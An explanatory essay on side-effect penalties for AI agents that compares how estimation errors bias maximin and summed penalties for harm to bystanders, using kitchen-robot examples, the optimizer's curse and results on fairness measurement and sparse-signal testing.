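# How Estimation Errors Affect Maximin and Summed Penalties for Harm to Bystanders

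## Penalties for harm to bystanders, and why the losses are only estimates

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when its actions cause harm that the task description didn't mention. Designers need such penalties because a reward function has to cover what the agent should leave alone as well as what it should achieve, and no designer can list everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot loses no reward for breaking the vase.

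Much of the harm at stake falls on bystanders, the people (or other agents) who are affected by an AI agent's actions but do not direct it. When an action affects several bystanders, the designer needs a rule for combining their losses into one penalty. A summed penalty adds the losses. A maximin penalty takes the largest loss, and is called maximin because minimizing that loss maximizes the position of whoever is worst off. If the agent knew every loss exactly, choosing between these rules would be a moral question about whether sparing one person a large loss justifies small losses to many. But agents have only estimates, and errors affect the two rules differently. The largest estimate tends to have a large upward error, while independent errors partly cancel in a sum.

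### A robot in a shared kitchen

Suppose a robot tidies the kitchen of a shared flat while the residents are out. Its user, one of the residents, has told it to clear the worktop. The other three, who gave it no instructions, will cook there in the evening. If the robot packs everything onto the top shelf, the shortest of these three flatmates will lose six minutes using a stool and the other two will lose no time. If it spreads the things over the low cupboards, each of the three will lose three minutes searching. A robot that minimizes the summed penalty uses the shelf, because the total loss is 6 minutes rather than 9. The maximin penalty is the largest loss to any one flatmate, which is 6 minutes for the shelf and 3 for the cupboards, so a robot that minimizes it uses the cupboards.

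Behind these figures stands a value function, which assigns to each state of the world the total reward that someone can expect to collect from that state onward (usually with later rewards discounted). If a flatmate loses one point per minute spent in the kitchen, a half-hour dinner has a value of −30, and the same dinner with six minutes of searching has a value of −36. The loss is the value in some baseline state minus the value in the state the robot leaves behind, here −30 − (−36) = 6, so that positive numbers mean harm. A penalty weight β then puts the harm on the same scale as the task. The agent picks the action a with the highest

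task reward(a) − β × penalty(a).

The robot ignores the flatmates if β is zero, and may not tidy at all if β is very large, since almost anything it moves will inconvenience somebody. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still allowed their agent to complete its task.

The choice of baseline affects what an agent is penalized for. The simplest baseline is the initial state, but using it also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person eating a meal. Once the food is gone, any later task that involves it becomes impossible, so an agent rewarded for keeping such tasks possible has an incentive to take the food away from the person. They propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened under a default policy, such as doing nothing (the "no-op"). They leave open how to choose that policy, and in some environments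 "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning.

### Reward functions that count other people

Krakovna and colleagues measured side effects by what the agent itself could still accomplish afterwards. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues at the University of Toronto instead considered the welfare of others. They described their approach in a 2021 preprint, *Be Considerate*, and added experiments in a simulated kitchen in the 2022 version for the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. In the basic setting, the agent finishes its task before the others act, and each of them follows a fixed policy. Real situations are rarely separated this cleanly, but the preprint mentions a household robot that works while the residents are away as a reasonable approximation.

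The agent has a finite set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. On every ordinary step it receives α₁ · r₁, its own task reward times a coefficient. On the step that takes it into a terminal state s′ it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′),

where γ is the discount factor and F measures how good s′ is for everyone else. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". Their ratio α₂/α₁ does the work of the penalty weight β. The rules differ in F:

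| Rule | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected future return | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case over value functions | the smallest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0 |
| Negative change only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), with s₀ the initial state |
| Worst-off agent | the smallest αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′) over all agents i |

In the last row, Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess at agent i's value function, and each agent has a separate coefficient αᵢ in place of α₂. The preprint gives this formula. The conference paper describes the rule in a sentence and traces it to the maximin, or Rawlsian, measure of social welfare. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, restates the scheme with a robot chef in a student dormitory that must leave some milk for others and keep allergens out of their food.

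The worst-case rule and the worst-off rule are easy to confuse because a value function in the set may represent either a separate person or one of several guesses about the same person. The worst-case rule takes the minimum over every guess with a nonzero probability, so a guess with a probability of one in a thousand counts as much as one with a probability of nine in ten. The worst-off rule averages the guesses about each person, then takes the minimum across people. The two rules give the same result when there is only one guess per person and the coefficients are equal.

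All of these rules use levels of expected return, but a rule based on a minimum can rank actions differently if it uses losses instead. Suppose one flatmate is ill and has a value of −50 whatever the robot does, while another drops from −30 to −45 because of the robot. The lowest level is −50 either way, so the worst-off rule doesn't penalize the harm. The largest loss is 15, and a maximin penalty on losses penalizes the robot for all of it. The two versions are guaranteed to rank actions the same way only if everyone has the same baseline value. Expected future return doesn't have this problem, because subtracting fixed baseline values shifts the average by a constant and leaves the ranking unchanged.

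The negative-change rule can be rewritten as a penalty on losses, because min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)). In effect, the rule penalizes the agent for the average loss and counts every gain as zero. One person's gain therefore cannot offset another's loss, whereas it can under expected future return.

Since the agent is penalized only when it reaches a terminal state, it may do better by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under the expected-return rule if every step gives the agent a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted, and some policy is certain to finish from any state.

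#### The doll

In one of their examples, the rules lead an agent to treat the same object differently. Six agents each have their own entrance to a grid that contains a doll. Each wants to play with the doll and leave by its own entrance, and each loses a point for every step. Agent 1 goes first, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and gives equal probability to the value functions of the six agents. Under expected future return, which here is an average over agents, the best policy leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority. Under the worst-case rule, it minimizes the distance to the furthest agent. Under the negative-change rule, agent 1 leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. An agent that considers only its own future tasks, in the style of Krakovna and colleagues, drops the doll at its own entrance, and an agent with no extra reward term takes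 the doll with it when it leaves.

Suppose five people stand in a corridor at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres. The sum of their distances to the doll is smallest when the doll is at 2 metres, where the middle person stands. The largest distance is smallest when the doll is at 5 metres, halfway between the first and last person. If the agent misjudges the last person's position as 14 metres, the point that minimizes the sum stays at 2 metres, but the point that minimizes the largest distance moves to 7 metres.

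Errors of this kind could not arise in the experiments, because the agent either knew the others' value functions for certain or, in the doll example, chose among a handful of correct ones. The preprint lists as a limitation that it does not address how to acquire a realistic distribution over value functions, and suggests observing the environment, simulation or crowdsourcing as possible sources. The conference paper adds that an inaccurate distribution may produce behavior that fails to accommodate others or even harms them. Both papers also note that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the figures hard to compare even when each is correct in its own units.

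### Where the errors come from

In their kitchen experiments, Alamdari and colleagues included for comparison an agent with wrong estimates. It judges the state of the kitchen by its own value functions, as though the next cook had the same body and needs. In one scenario, the agent prepares food with peanuts and the next cook is allergic. Because the agent has no allergy, it takes one step to clean up rather than two to disinfect, and the next cook cannot prepare a meal at all. In another, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter cook has to take an extra step. Agents with the right value functions caused neither loss.

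A robot in a real home would have to learn such things from a few observations. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, built a tidying system that learns where each user wants things from a small number of earlier arrangements. Their benchmark, which a language model generated, has six arrangements for each user and room. Users' habits can defy common sense. For example, some people keep belongings in view because they forget what they cannot see, and their system looks like clutter to a robot with little evidence. The scenes may also contain objects that somebody put in the wrong place. If the observations have independent errors of the same typical size, averaging k of them multiplies that error by 1/√k, so it takes four observations to halve the error of one.

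Learning the value functions adds further errors. Krakovna and colleagues used function approximators that estimate the values of many future tasks at once, and their algorithm computes the extra reward from a random sample of hypothetical tasks. An approximator can have different errors in different states, and a finite sample leaves some tasks out.

The losses are also estimates because we have to infer what people want from what they do. The best recent measurements of how well this can be done come from testing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, on individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to users' questions. Human raters found both answers in each pair to be of high general quality, but one meets the particular user's criteria and the other avoids them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best model, Gemini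 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time depending on the subject, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 74%. The models saw no information about the user in this comparison, so the figures mostly show how well knowledge of general taste predicts one person's taste.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, gave their model a record of each user's earlier choices and tested it on real people's choices between chatbot answers. Their best version predicted 76% of choices in one dataset and 68% in the other. Llama 3.1 8B, the model they started from, reached only 59% and 56% when it had users' earlier choices in its prompt but no special training. We can roughly estimate the size of the error by assuming that the two answers always differ in true appeal by the same gap, and that the error in estimating this gap is normally distributed. The error's standard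 deviation would then be about 1.4 times the gap at 76% accuracy and about 2.1 times the gap at 68%.

A designer might instead have a language model play the bystanders and ask it how they would fare. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can stand in for real people. They built "digital twins" by giving the model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from the person's by 25% of the length of the scale. The error was 37% for random answers and 27% for a model given no information about the person, so the 500 answers improved accuracy very little. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20. Even after the best linear rescaling, a predictor with that correlation leaves an error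 about 98% as large as the spread among people, so it hardly distinguishes one person from the next. Other base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do markedly better.

These errors also have a pattern. The twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they stood for. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, where GPT-4 and several open models filled in a personality questionnaire as particular users, based on those users' social-media posts. The models did better on people near the middle of a trait than on people at the extremes, for whom the answers often stayed close to central values. More text did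 not reliably reduce the error. Those models are now old, so the study's error sizes deserve less weight than those of Peng and colleagues.

This research studied tastes, opinions and personality, not losses to bystanders, and a loss of six minutes may well be easier to predict than an opinion on hiring algorithms. But a loss depends on what the person wanted, and the evidence suggests that errors in estimating wants are about as large as the real differences between people. Estimates also tend toward the average, which is a particular problem for a maximin penalty because the estimates are likely to miss what is unusual about the bystanders the rule exists to protect, such as those with unusual allergies or routines.

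### Notation, and the optimizer's curse

Write Lᵢ(a) for the true loss of bystander i under action a, and Xᵢ(a) for the agent's loss estimate. Then

Xᵢ(a) = Lᵢ(a) + eᵢ(a),

where eᵢ(a) is the error. In the simplest case the errors average zero, have the same standard deviation σ and are independent of one another. The studies above give reason to doubt each of these assumptions, but they make a clean starting point. With n bystanders, the summed penalty is S(a) = X₁(a) + … + Xₙ(a), and dividing by n gives the average penalty. The maximin penalty M(a) is the largest of the Xᵢ(a), and the flagged bystander is the one it belongs to, who may or may not be the one with the largest true loss.

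Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The selection produces the bias, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate happens to be too high.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in one chain of inequalities. Let t(k) be the true value of option k and y(k) an unbiased estimate of it. Let p be the option with the highest estimate, which the decision maker picks, and b the option with the highest true value.

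1. y(p) − t(p) ≥ y(p) − t(b), because no option has a higher true value than b.
2. y(p) − t(b) ≥ y(b) − t(b), because no option has a higher estimate than p.
3. y(b) − t(b) averages zero, because the true values alone determine b and its estimate is unbiased. So y(p) − t(p), the amount by which the decision maker overestimates the chosen option, averages zero or more.

The argument needs neither normal errors nor independent ones, nor errors of equal size. Those details decide how large the overestimate is.

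In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate expects to gain 0.85 but on average gains nothing. With ten options, the overestimate averages 1.54. It is smaller when the errors are positively correlated, and it disappears when every estimate has the same error, because no option can then look better than the others by luck.

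Three equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. When the options differ, the best one wins more often and the disappointment falls, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced the original figures for unequal options to a simulation error. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 given in the 2006 paper. The decision maker still picks the right option 73% of the time in that case, so the winning estimate can be considerably too high even when most choices are good. *The optimizer's curse*, a July 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, similarly argues that the optimizer need not be deciding badly, and that the mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value. Smith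 and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate toward a prior expectation.

The curse affects an agent with a maximin penalty in two ways. Within a single action, the penalty is the highest of several noisy loss estimates, so the proof applies with bystanders in place of options and losses in place of values. The loss estimated for the bystander with the highest estimate is too high on average, by an amount that tends to grow with the number of bystanders. If the three flatmates each truly lose three minutes and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of two minutes, the maximin penalty averages 4.7 minutes instead of 3, while the summed penalty averages the correct 9. Choosing between actions creates a bias in the opposite direction, because an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated penalty favors actions whose harm it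 has underestimated, whether the penalty is a maximum or a sum.

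## What a maximum and a sum do to errors when one action is scored

Suppose the robot scores only one action, so there is no bias yet from choosing among actions. As before, the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, and here they are also normally distributed. Correlated or unequal errors would change the figures below.

The error in the summed penalty is e₁ + … + eₙ. If each error averages zero, so does their sum, and the summed penalty is unbiased even if the errors are correlated or far from normally distributed.

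The maximin penalty is too high on average, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. The largest estimate is never below the estimate for the bystander who truly loses most, and that estimate is right on average.

The same result follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function of noisy numbers is at least the function's value at their averages. The maximum is a convex function. For example, if two flatmates each lose three minutes and the robot's estimates are equally likely to be 2 and 4 or 4 and 2, each estimate is right on average. In both cases the sum is 6, which is correct, but the maximum is 4, although nobody loses more than 3. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) uses the inequality to explain a well-known fault in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm that takes the highest of several noisy action values overestimates the reward it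 can get.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, gave the exact condition under which the bias vanishes: everyone who shares the largest true loss must also have the largest estimate, with probability one. Independent normal errors never meet this condition when there are two or more bystanders. Nor can a cleverer formula remove the bias in every case. The largest true loss has a kink at the point where one person's loss overtakes another's, whereas the average of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly, so the two cannot agree everywhere. Corrections can still make the bias smaller.

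### How large the bias is

When all the true losses are equal, the bias is c(n) × σ, where c(n) is the average of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. The largest error is below x only if all n errors are. As Ben-Haim shows, the probability of this is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. With ten bystanders, the chance that no error is positive is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a maximin penalty over ten people with equal losses is almost certain to be too high.

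No simple exact formula gives c(n) for every n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, on gwern.net, lists values from numerical integration for up to 200 draws. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, and another for the standard deviation of the largest draw. The table compares these figures with the standard deviations of the sum, σ√n, and the average, σ/√n. All entries are in units of σ.

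| Bystanders | Upward bias of the maximum, c(n) | Standard deviation of the maximum | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 | 31.6 | 0.03 |

The bias grows slowly with n: going from 100 bystanders to 1,000 adds 0.73σ, and the bias never exceeds σ√(2 ln n). The maximum also varies less from one set of errors to the next as n grows, because a large group nearly always contains an error of about the expected size. With 100 bystanders, the maximum is about 2.5σ too high, give or take 0.4σ.

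The sum has no such offset, but it varies far more than the maximum. van Hasselt proved that the variance of the largest estimate is at most the sum of the individual variances. If the errors are independent, that total equals the variance of the summed penalty, so the maximum can't have a higher variance than the summed penalty.

### Why "amplifies" and "damps" depend on the scale

In the table, the common claim that a maximum amplifies errors and a sum damps them holds on one scale but not on another.

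Suppose ten people share the kitchen, each truly loses three minutes, and σ is two minutes. The maximin penalty should be 3 but averages 6.1, and its typical error (the root mean square, which counts both bias and spread) is 3.3 minutes. The summed penalty averages the correct 30, with a typical error of 6.3 minutes. The sum's error is nearly twice the maximum's in minutes, but it is 21% of the true value, compared with 110% for the maximum. The average penalty has a typical error of 0.6 minutes, also 21% of its true value of 3.

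For a fixed number of bystanders, the sum and the average are the same rule in different units, so the difference between 6.3 and 0.6 can matter only through the penalty weight β. A designer who replaces a maximin penalty with a sum can keep β the same, so that an extra minute for the person who is clearly worst off adds the same penalty as before. The typical error in the agent's score then rises from 3.3β to 6.3β. The designer can instead divide β by ten, so that a minute lost by everybody adds the same penalty as before. The typical error then falls to 0.63β.

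A sum therefore damps errors when they are measured relative to total harm, or when the designer scales the sum like an average. If β stays fixed while the number of bystanders n grows, the noise in a summed penalty grows with √n, unlike the noise in a maximin penalty. The maximum's particular weakness is a consistent bias in its error, which no choice of β removes.

### When the true losses differ

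The bias shrinks as the true losses move apart, as the disappointment does in Smith and Winkler's example of three unequal options. Their options correspond to three bystanders whose true losses are −Δ, 0 and Δ, measured from the middle loss in units of σ. The table gives the disappointment they published in 2006, the figure from their 2007 correction, and the chance of flagging the right person.

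| Distance Δ between losses | Printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of flagging the right bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% (all three tie) |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |

The original simulation behind the 2006 column seems to have compared the winning estimate with the best true value instead of the true value of the option that won. Smith and Winkler did not describe the error, but the figures suggest this explanation. At a distance of 1, the largest of the three estimates averages 1.22. The flagged bystander's true loss averages only 0.68, because about a quarter of the time another bystander loses more. The difference is 0.54, the corrected figure. Subtracting the largest true loss, which is 1, from 1.22 instead gives 0.22, the 2006 figure. The other rows fit the same pattern.

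If this reading is right, the 2006 column is correct for a different question, one that is more relevant to a maximin penalty. The penalty is supposed to equal the largest true loss, and it exceeds that loss by 0.22σ on average. The corrected figure of 0.54σ matters to anyone who acts on who was flagged, for example by compensating that person. Suppose σ is two minutes and three flatmates truly lose 1, 3 and 5 minutes. The maximin penalty averages 5.4 minutes, close to the correct 5. The flagged flatmate loses only 4.4 minutes on average, because the robot sometimes flags the wrong person.

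The bias is therefore largest when the bystanders' losses are alike. A designer then has the least reason to prefer a maximum, because the average equals the largest loss and is much easier to estimate. When one of three bystanders loses 2σ more than the others, the bias of the penalty is only 0.05σ. The gap has to be wider in larger groups. Among 100 bystanders, one person's loss has to exceed everyone else's by about 3σ before the bias drops to roughly 0.2σ, because the highest of the other 99 estimates is about 2.5σ too high.

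### Limits on the error

How bad can the error get? Cyrus Cousins has worked this out for a whole family of rules that includes both the average and the maximum. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, studied how to measure total harm, or "malfare", across several groups of people. The measures are power means,

Mₚ = (w₁S₁ᵖ + … + w_gS_gᵖ)^(1/p),

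where Sᵢ is the loss of group i (zero or more), g is the number of groups, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. A group can be a single bystander. Setting p = 1 gives the average, and letting p grow without limit gives the maximum.

For every p of 1 or more, the error in the power mean is at most the largest error in any single loss estimate. With the maximum, for example, if no estimate is off by more than two minutes, the highest estimate is within two minutes of the highest true loss. A maximin penalty can therefore be off by as much as the worst single error, but no more. A plain sum can be off by more, because ten estimates that are each two minutes too high make the sum twenty minutes too high.

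The limit is often much larger than the actual error. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, gives the example of two groups whose well-being is 4 ± 1 and 9 ± 8. The lower of the two must lie between 1 and 5, so the estimate of 4 is off by at most 3, although the general limit would allow an error of 8. For the average, the limit also does not account for errors cancelling out. If ten errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the largest has an average size of about 1.9σ, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.32σ.

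Cousins also worked out how much data such a measure needs. If losses range from 0 to r and the agent has m observations of each group, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated harm is within

r × √(ln(2g/δ) / (2m))

of the truth, for every p of 1 or more. The number of groups appears only inside a logarithm. With δ at 5%, going from 10 groups to 1,000 widens the margin by about a third, while quadrupling the observations of each group halves it.

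The 2022 paper turns to bias. The obvious way to estimate total harm is to put the estimated losses into the formula as if they were true, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. Cousins proved that for p of 1 or more the plug-in estimate is never too low on average, and that its upward bias is at most

r × ln(e·g) / (3m) + √(2v × ln(e·g) / m).

In the bound for the maximum, e is the base of natural logarithms and v is the largest variance of a single observation in any group. When all groups have the same variance, v/m is the variance σ² of each loss estimate, so the second term equals σ√(2(1 + ln g)). For ten bystanders that is 2.6σ, whereas normal errors produce 1.54σ. The bound is looser because it does not assume normal errors, but it grows with the number of people at about the same slow rate as c(n).

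### The same bias in measurements of fairness

Researchers who test AI models for fairness face a similar problem. They estimate a model's accuracy for each group of people, then combine the estimates into one measure of inequality. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six such measures. Three of them, such as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, depend on extremes. The other three, including the variance, use every group.

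One simulation study divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. The model's true accuracy rose in equal steps across the groups, from a varying lower bound to 90%, and results were averaged over 1,000 simulations for each setting. All six measures of unfairness came out too high, even when the model was equally accurate for every group, and the excess grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the only difference is the number of categories.

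This is a harsher test than adding bystanders at a constant σ, because splitting the same 5,000 people into more groups leaves fewer people in each. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error for one group rises from about 1 percentage point with 5 groups to about 5 points with 150. Over the same range, c(n) rises from 1.16 to 2.65. Most of the extra error in the extremes therefore comes from having less data per group, and a smaller part comes from having more groups. An agent that divides a fixed number of observations among more bystanders would face both effects.

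The results also show that the bias affects measures other than extremes. The variance between groups is too high by exactly the average squared standard error of the group estimates, because noise spreads the estimates out just as real differences do. Random errors push the six measures up more than down, as they do the maximum, but this isn't true of a plain average.

Lum and colleagues could correct the variance by subtracting the excess. But the bias returned when they used the bootstrap, which gauges uncertainty by resampling the data, because the original data already contain sampling noise and resampling adds about as much again. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance, even after this correction. With a second correction for the added noise, more than 99% did. Checking a maximin penalty by resampling should produce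 a similar shift.

The distortion can change conclusions drawn from real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult income dataset, which has 1994 census records for 48,842 people. They compared its performance across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. Without correction, the classifier's rate of correctly identifying high earners appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero, but there were too few data on small groups to tell whether the classifier treated the groups equally.

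*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), an image-classification benchmark, reports this problem for the accuracy of the worst-served group, a direct counterpart of the maximin penalty. The benchmark has a diversity setting K that produces K² groups. Raising K from 4 to 8 increases the number of groups from 16 to 64 and c(n) from 1.77 to 2.34, so the lowest measured accuracy falls even if the classifier is no worse for any group. The paper warns that the measure is unreliable when there are many groups with few examples each.

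### One large harm or many small ones

So far the sum has looked better unless one loss stands out. But when an action causes harm, an agent also needs the penalty to rise by more than noise alone would move it. Choosing a rule is therefore a detection problem, and the better rule depends on how the harm is distributed.

If an action harms none of 100 bystanders, the sum of their estimated losses averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10σ, and the largest estimate averages 2.51σ, with a standard deviation of 0.43σ. If one person instead loses 5σ, the sum rises by 5σ, which is half its standard deviation and easy to mistake for noise. The maximum rises by about 2.5σ, nearly six times its standard deviation of 0.43σ.

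If everyone loses 0.5σ instead, the sum rises by 50σ, or five of its standard deviations. The maximum rises by only 0.5σ, a little more than one of its standard deviations, which would be easy to miss.

For a fair comparison, each rule has an alarm threshold that noise alone would cross 5% of the time. The thresholds are 16.4σ for the sum and 3.28σ for the maximum. The table shows how often each rule would raise the alarm at these thresholds.

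| Harm among 100 bystanders | Total harm | Alarm from the sum | Alarm from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person loses 5σ | 5σ | 13% | 96% |
| Everyone loses 0.5σ | 50σ | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Everyone loses 0.05σ | 5σ | 13% | 6% |

The last row has the same total harm as the first, so the sum, which depends only on the total, raises the alarm equally often in both. The sum detects harm to a single person four times out of five if that person loses about 25σ, while the maximum does so at a loss of about 4σ. When the harm falls on everyone equally, the same detection rate requires a loss per person of 0.25σ with the sum and about 1.1σ with the maximum. The two rules detect harm equally often when it falls equally on about eleven of the hundred people.

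Statisticians know this as the difference between sparse and dense signals. When they test whether any of a long list of quantities differs from zero, as when a geneticist looks for a few active genes among thousands, they compare tests based on sums with tests based on the largest value. *Rank-based Maxsum test for high dimensional regression coefficient* (2026) reports that, in regression, tests based on sums do well if many coefficients differ from zero, while tests based on the maximum are often much more powerful if only a few do. In simulations, *Adaptive Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2025) likewise found the sum best for dense signals and the maximum best for extremely sparse ones. Many of the sum-based tests add squares, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. A summed penalty adds the estimates themselves, which suits small, widespread harm but lets one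 person's gain cancel another's loss.

In theory, the boundary lies near the square root of the number of quantities, n. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) calls a signal sparse if the number of nonzero entries grows more slowly than √n, and notes that a sum of squares is typically much more powerful for denser signals. For 100 bystanders, √n is 10, close to the break-even point of eleven.

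Even for sparse signals, the maximum is not always the best test. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) identifies a range of signal strengths in which a test based on the maximum fails but another test, called higher criticism, succeeds. Higher criticism checks for an excess of fairly large values, so it can detect a group of victims even when no single victim stands out. That result assumes that all the signals are equally strong. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* found that the maximum is optimal when the strengths vary according to a normal distribution or one in which very large values are more common. Harm to bystanders may well vary in this way, since the same misplaced jar may delay one person by a few seconds and leave another without a meal.

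A designer who does not know how harm will be distributed can use both the maximum and the sum. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) converts the result of each test into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme from noise alone, and combines the two so that a very small p-value from either test can dominate the combined result. The combined test can detect changes in a few quantities or in many, and the designer does not need to know how many changed.

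The bias of the maximum doesn't matter for an alarm, because the alarm's threshold already allows for how high noise alone pushes the largest estimate. A maximin penalty has no such allowance, so if an action harms none of 100 bystanders, the penalty still averages about 2.5σ × β. A summed penalty averages zero in the same case.

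## Errors that are unequal, shared, cut off at zero or occasionally huge

An agent rarely knows all its bystanders equally well. A robot that has watched three flatmates for a year may have met their visitor only once, so its estimate of the visitor's loss will have a much larger error. If that error averages zero, the summed penalty becomes noisier but stays unbiased, while a maximin penalty may start to depend on the wrong person.

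### People the agent knows little about

Suppose nine bystanders each truly lose 2 minutes, and the robot's estimates of their losses have a standard deviation of 1 minute. A tenth person loses nothing, but the estimate for this person has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The highest of the first nine estimates averages 3.5 minutes. The tenth estimate exceeds all nine 24% of the time. When it does, the maximin penalty depends entirely on someone the action does not harm, and it averages 6.4 minutes. The table shows what happens when only the error for the tenth person changes.

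| Error size for the unharmed person | Chance of flagging that person | Average maximin penalty (correct: 2) | Standard deviation of the sum (correct total: 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 24% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 36% | 6.0 | 10.4 |

The chance of flagging the unharmed person never reaches 50%, because half of the errors are negative.

The sum also becomes less accurate. With an error size of 5, the tenth person contributes 25 of the 34 units of variance in the sum, or 74%. But the sum still averages the correct total of 18, and its typical error is 32% of that total. The typical error of the maximum is 2.9 minutes, or 143% of the correct value.

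The same effect appears in maps of disease. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes a map of kidney cancer rates in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West. Both groups have small populations, and a county of 100 people has one of the lowest rates in the country if nobody dies of the disease and one of the highest if one person does. A maximin rule uses only the top of a list of such rates, where small counties look dangerous.

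Decision makers have made expensive mistakes by looking at only one end of a ranking. Wainer found that six of the 50 best-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as chance would predict. Results like this encouraged foundations to pay for splitting up large schools. But nine of the 50 worst-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest.

The size of the effect depends on how unevenly the data are spread. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, calculated it for radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Government agencies had measured 5,677 homes in the mid-Atlantic states, between 1 and 261 in each of 274 counties. Gelman and Price kept these sample sizes but assumed that a county's true radon level was unrelated to the number of homes measured there. They set a threshold that 10% of the county averages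 would exceed. Their formula gives a county with one measured home a 20% chance of exceeding it, and a county with 261 measured homes a 7% chance.

Poor knowledge can also hide harm. If the tenth person in the kitchen example truly loses 6 minutes, more than anyone else, a robot with an error size of 5 flags somebody else 31% of the time. This is a serious problem for a maximin rule, because the people it is meant to protect are often the ones with the least data. Cousins makes this point about marginalized groups, which researchers have often studied too little. Cousins also observes that an average depends on how precise the estimates are across all groups, while a maximin measure depends more on their precision for the worst-off. But the kitchen example shows that imprecise estimates for people who are doing well are harmless to a maximin penalty only while the errors are too small to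 make one of those people appear to be the worst-off.

In machine learning experiments, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared two ways of tuning algorithms that must serve several groups: by total loss and by the loss of the worst-served group. With 26,000 training examples, tuning for the worst-served group generally improved that group's results. With only 260, the worst-group loss was so noisy that total loss was often the more reliable guide. Tuning one algorithm for the worst-served group could even produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning it for total loss.

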